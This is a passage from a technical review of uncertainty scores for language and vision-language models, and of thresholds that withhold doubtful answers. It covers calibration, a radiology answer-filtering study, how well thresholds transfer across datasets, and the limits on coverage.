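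The waiting time does not have to grow as fast, because the samples are independent and can run in parallel. For an 8-billion-parameter text-only reasoning model, Wang, Su and colleagues measured 31 seconds for one response and 43 seconds for that response plus five samples, an increase of about 40 percent. The operator still pays to generate all six responses.

Fewer samples may be enough if the system also prompts the model for its confidence. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three text-only reasoning models on 17 tasks. Combining agreement between answers with stated confidence over two samples worked better than either signal alone with many more samples. On MathVista, majority agreement kept improving as Welch and colleagues added samples, while predictive entropy improved less reliably.

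Tracking the model's uncertainty about its final answer through a single chain takes less compute. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) did this with a text-only Qwen2.5-7B model on 300 grade-school maths problems, using about 1,500 tokens per problem. Chains in which the entropy fell at every step were right 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for the rest. This may not carry over to VLMs, since on MathVista confidence rose almost equally for right and wrong answers.

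## Using the scores to withhold answers

A system that withholds doubtful answers needs a threshold for the uncertainty score. It gives the answer if the score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise declines to answer or passes the question to a person.

To set the threshold, the operator collects held-out questions that have known answers and resemble the ones users will ask. The model answers them, and the operator sorts the answers from least to most uncertain. The threshold is the highest uncertainty score at which the error rate among the accepted answers stays within the limit.

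The error rate among accepted answers is only an estimate. If 20 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could be 28 percent. A cautious operator uses more questions or aims for an error rate well below the limit.

### Ranking and calibrated probability

A threshold set this way requires only that the score rank answers well, but other decisions require the probability of error. Suppose a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a withheld one. The system should then answer only if the probability of error is below 20 percent, and we can't tell from an entropy of 0.5 nats whether it is.

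Probabilities of error are calibrated if they match how often the answers are wrong. For example, 20 percent of the answers given a 20 percent chance of error should be wrong. A score can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, a score that gives every answer a 40 percent chance of error is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. A score that gives every right answer a 1 percent chance of error and every wrong answer a 2 percent chance has an AUROC of 1, but it is poorly calibrated because all the answers given a 2 percent chance of error are wrong.

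Seifi and colleagues used held-out questions to convert each score into a probability of error. They divided the scores into eight bins, gave each bin its observed error rate, and adjusted the rates so that they never fell as the score rose. The average gap between predicted and observed error rates was then 0.11 to 0.13 for every score, no better than the 0.11 for a constant guess. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, also depends on how well a score ranks the answers. It was 0.192 for kernel language entropy, 0.204 for semantic entropy and 0.233 for the constant guess (lower is better).

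Converting scores this way hardly changes their order, so it does little to help a system choose which answers to withhold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers that can decline to answer.

### Filtering answers about radiological images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models since replaced by newer ones. The test used 706 images, each with one question. The VQA-Med 2019 benchmark supplied 500 of them, with equal numbers of questions about the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. The other 206 were clinical cases for which four radiologists had agreed on a diagnosis.

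Each model answered every question once at temperature 0.1 and 15 times at temperature 1. The same model then judged which of the 15 answers meant the same thing. A medical student checked whether the answers were correct and referred uncertain cases to two radiologists.

The thresholds were 0.6 and 0.3, about a half and a quarter of the highest possible score. Wienholt and colleagues used base-10 logarithms, so these equal 1.38 and 0.69 nats. Even the stricter threshold, 0.3, is fairly lenient. If nine samples give one diagnosis and six give another, the score is 0.29 and the system still answers.

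Each cell gives the accuracy and the number of questions answered:

| Model and questions | No filter | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, VQA-Med | 59.0% of 500 | 72.2% of 392 | 79.0% of 305 |
| GPT-4o, clinical cases | 34.0% of 206 | 43.0% of 107 | 48.3% of 29 |
| GPT-4o, all | 51.7% of 706 | 65.9% of 499 | 76.3% of 334 |
| GPT-4.1, VQA-Med | 63.2% of 500 | 69.4% of 447 | 76.1% of 373 |
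| GPT-4.1, clinical cases | 34.5% of 206 | 38.0% of 179 | 45.2% of 126 |
| GPT-4.1, all | 54.8% of 706 | 60.4% of 626 | 68.3% of 499 |

Two of the combined figures given here differ from those in the paper, which prints 62.9 percent instead of 65.9 and 63.8 percent instead of 68.3. The printed figures conflict with the paper's own counts and reported gains.

At the stricter threshold, GPT-4o answered 47 percent of the questions and GPT-4.1 answered 71 percent. For GPT-4o, the filter withheld 262 of 341 wrong answers, but also 110 of 365 right ones. All the gains were statistically significant except the one based on 29 clinical cases.

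### How much of the gain comes from dropping hard questions

GPT-4o got 82 percent of the questions about the type of scan right but only 14 percent of those about abnormalities. The stricter filter kept 114 of the 125 scan-type questions and 11 of the 125 abnormality questions. Accuracy would therefore have risen even if the filter had picked questions at random within each type.

The paper's counts for its eight types of question and image allow an estimate of this effect. If the 334 accepted answers were only as accurate as the average for their type, 69.5 percent would be right. So 17.8 of the 24.6 points gained come from changing the mix of questions, and 6.8 from separating right and wrong answers within a type. For GPT-4.1, the split is 9.5 and 4.0 points.

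A simple rule does nearly as well for GPT-4o. If it answered only the questions about scan type, plane and organ, it would answer 375 questions with 74 percent accuracy, without any extra samples. This rule was chosen with hindsight, although it is easy to guess in advance that naming a disease is harder than recognising an MRI scan.

The filter also removes most of the questions a doctor would want help with. Of the 331 questions that asked for an abnormality or a diagnosis, GPT-4o answered 40 and got 18 right.

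The stricter threshold still let through 79 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and 158 of GPT-4.1's, or half of GPT-4.1's errors. GPT-4o wrongly described one scan as a "Noncontrast MRI" and its samples all agreed, so no threshold could have caught the mistake. GPT-4.1 answered 31 abnormality questions with little disagreement among its samples, and got 28 of them wrong. Its accuracy on them was 9.7 percent, compared with 12.8 percent on all the abnormality questions. Wienholt and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say that a radiologist must verify the answers in safety-critical use.

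### Why a threshold may not transfer

GPT-4o answers 499 of the 706 questions at a threshold of 0.6, and GPT-4.1 answers the same number at 0.3. GPT-4.1's samples vary less, so a threshold chosen for GPT-4o lets through more answers from GPT-4.1. Wienholt and colleagues recommend setting the threshold separately for each model.

A threshold can also fail when the questions change but the model doesn't. Seifi and colleagues set one threshold per model and score on a mixture of benchmarks, then measured how often each threshold correctly separated right answers from wrong ones. On ScienceQA, P(true), in which the model judges its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.77, but its threshold classified only 64 percent of the answers correctly. The models were right 85 percent of the time, so accepting every answer would have done better. On MMMU, where the models were usually wrong, the threshold for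 semantic entropy did worse than rejecting every answer. Samples agree more often on multiple-choice questions, so a threshold suited to free-form answers is probably too lenient for them.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured the problem on questions without images. They set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then checked how far the share caught on new questions differed from the target. These are the average differences, in percentage points, for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

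| Score | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on other factual questions | Set on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 3.2 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 4.7 | 6.2 | 17.3 |
| Eigenvalue score | 4.2 | 3.5 | 19.1 |

Kernel language entropy often ranks answers better than semantic entropy, but its threshold transferred less well from maths to trivia. AUROC doesn't measure how well a threshold transfers, because it doesn't depend on any particular threshold.

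A threshold set on one dataset can also make a system withhold every answer on another. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models answered no questions from ARC, a multiple-choice benchmark, under thresholds set on another, MMLU. For VLMs, *SIEVES* (2026) tested a trained score that rates the visual evidence for an answer. It set a threshold on 3,695 answers from one model and applied it to another model's answers on five datasets. The score remained useful in many settings, but the results did not establish that the error rate would stay within a limit.

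### Answers that agree but miss the question

Samples can agree and still fail to answer the question. When asked where a pair of forceps was, one surgical VLM instead described what the forceps were doing. A filter based on nearest-neighbour entropy, which measures how similar the samples are without grouping them, accepted the answer.

Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust the Answer*, try to correct this by weighting each sample by its relevance to the question. They measure relevance in one of three ways: the closeness of embeddings, entailment between question and answer, or a model trained to rank search results. A softmax turns the relevance values into weights, w, that sum to one:

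weighted similarity of answers i and j = wᵢ × similarity of i and j × wⱼ

The weighted similarities then replace the ordinary ones in the entropy formula, which here leaves out each answer's similarity to itself.

The printed formula barely distinguishes identical answers from unrelated ones. If 20 answers are identical and equally relevant, each has a weight of 1/20, so every similarity shrinks by a factor of 400. With a scale factor of 1, this raises the score from −3.94 to −2.95, while 20 answers with nothing in common would score −2.94. Carlini and colleagues flag answers that score −3.5 or higher, so this version would flag everything. Their software must scale the values differently, because some of their published examples score as low as −3.81.

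The tests covered five models, with 20 samples per question, on three question sets: the original questions about surgical images, reworded versions of them, and a separate dataset. The embedding version had a higher AUROC than ordinary nearest-neighbour entropy in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, the ranking-model version in 5 and the entailment version in 4. Rewording could undo a large gain, as with Llama 3.2, where the ranking-model version's AUROC fell from 0.789 on the original questions to 0.528 when only the wording changed.

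Carlini and colleagues nevertheless recommend the entailment version for use with a fixed threshold, because it classified up to 98 percent of answers correctly. The results on the original questions suggest a less favourable explanation:

| Model | Average word overlap with the expected answer | Correctly classified, ordinary score | Correctly classified, entailment version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 0.23 | 22% | 98% |
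| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.39 | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.44 | 56% | 69% |
| SurgicalGPT | 0.59 | 82% | 35% |
| PitVQA | 0.78 | 98% | 1% |

A detector that flags every answer as wrong is correct exactly as often as the model is wrong. The entailment version's results fit this pattern. Its accuracy is nearly perfect for the model whose answers overlap least with the expected ones and close to zero for the model whose answers overlap most.

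The labels are also unreliable, because an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the expected answer was at least 0.5. For example, MedGemma said a needle driver was being used when asked for its status, while the expected answer was "looping". This answer scored exactly 0.5, and the paper lists it as correct.

### Coverage compared with a perfect ranking

A well-chosen threshold can't make up for a poor ranking. Seifi and colleagues measured coverage at a risk limit of 20 percent and compared it with what a perfect ranking would allow. With a perfect ranking, the system gives every right answer, and these make up 80 percent of the answers it gives, so the highest possible coverage is the model's accuracy divided by 0.8. On long answers, average accuracy was 55.6 percent, which allows a coverage of 0.556 ÷ 0.8 = 0.70, but the best uncertainty score reached a coverage of 0.36.

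| | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% |
| Coverage with a perfect ranking | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Best single score | 0.51 (kernel language entropy) | 0.65 (P(true)) | 0.36 (P(true)) |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The best scores therefore achieve between 52 and 76 percent of the possible coverage. On short answers, kernel language entropy's average coverage of 0.51 comes from about 0.95 on ScienceQA, where the models rarely made mistakes, 0.49 on MM-Vet and 0.08 on MMMU. No score achieved coverage above 0.20 on MMMU, although a perfect ranking would allow about 0.57.

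Confident errors cause much of the shortfall. When all ten samples agree, discrete semantic entropy is zero, so no threshold can separate these questions. If more than 20 percent of these answers are wrong, the system can't safely give any of them, and adding less certain answers rarely helps.

Choosing a better model can raise coverage more than choosing a better score. Average coverage ranged from 0.17 to 0.46 across the scores and from 0.20 to 0.61 across the twelve models, mainly because the models differed so much in accuracy.

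### Whether eleven runs are worth the cost

Averaged over all benchmarks, eleven runs per question gave a coverage of 0.41 with semantic entropy and 0.46 with kernel language entropy. P(true) reached 0.45 with two runs.

Seifi and colleagues' rule chooses between token entropy and P(true) by answer length. With an extra run in which the model may reply "unknown", it reached a coverage of 0.48 with three runs. Using semantic or kernel language entropy for answers of more than 60 words increased the number of runs to about six without improving coverage.

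The extra run improved the average AUROC but left average coverage at 0.48. Most of the answers it flagged were probably already too uncertain to give. Abstention is a poor filter on its own, with a coverage of 0.17, because it can't rank the answers it doesn't flag.

Token entropy and P(true) need token probabilities, so the combined rule doesn't work on models that return only text. Sampling is easier to justify for those models. Asking for a confidence score in words takes a single run, but its coverage was 0.28, compared with 0.46 for kernel language entropy, which also needs only text.

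Comparing the answers can account for much of the cost of sampling. Wienholt and colleagues estimated that each question cost 11 cents for GPT-4o's samples and 61 cents for judging whether they meant the same thing. Each answer given therefore cost about $1.50, since fewer than half the questions were answered. Fifteen samples require 210 judgements if the judge tests every pair in both directions. If all the samples share one meaning, comparing each only with the first takes 28 judgements, and merging identically worded answers beforehand reduces the number further.

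A separately trained model can avoid repeated sampling. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained one to estimate the reliability of other models' answers to questions with and without images. Its average AUROC was 0.814 on thirteen models that were not in its training data, including GPT-6 Astra, and 0.862 on models that were. On the open models among the thirteen, it far outperformed sampling-based scores. However, it needs labelled answers for training, and the operator must still set and check a threshold for each new model, even if the AUROC on that model is good.
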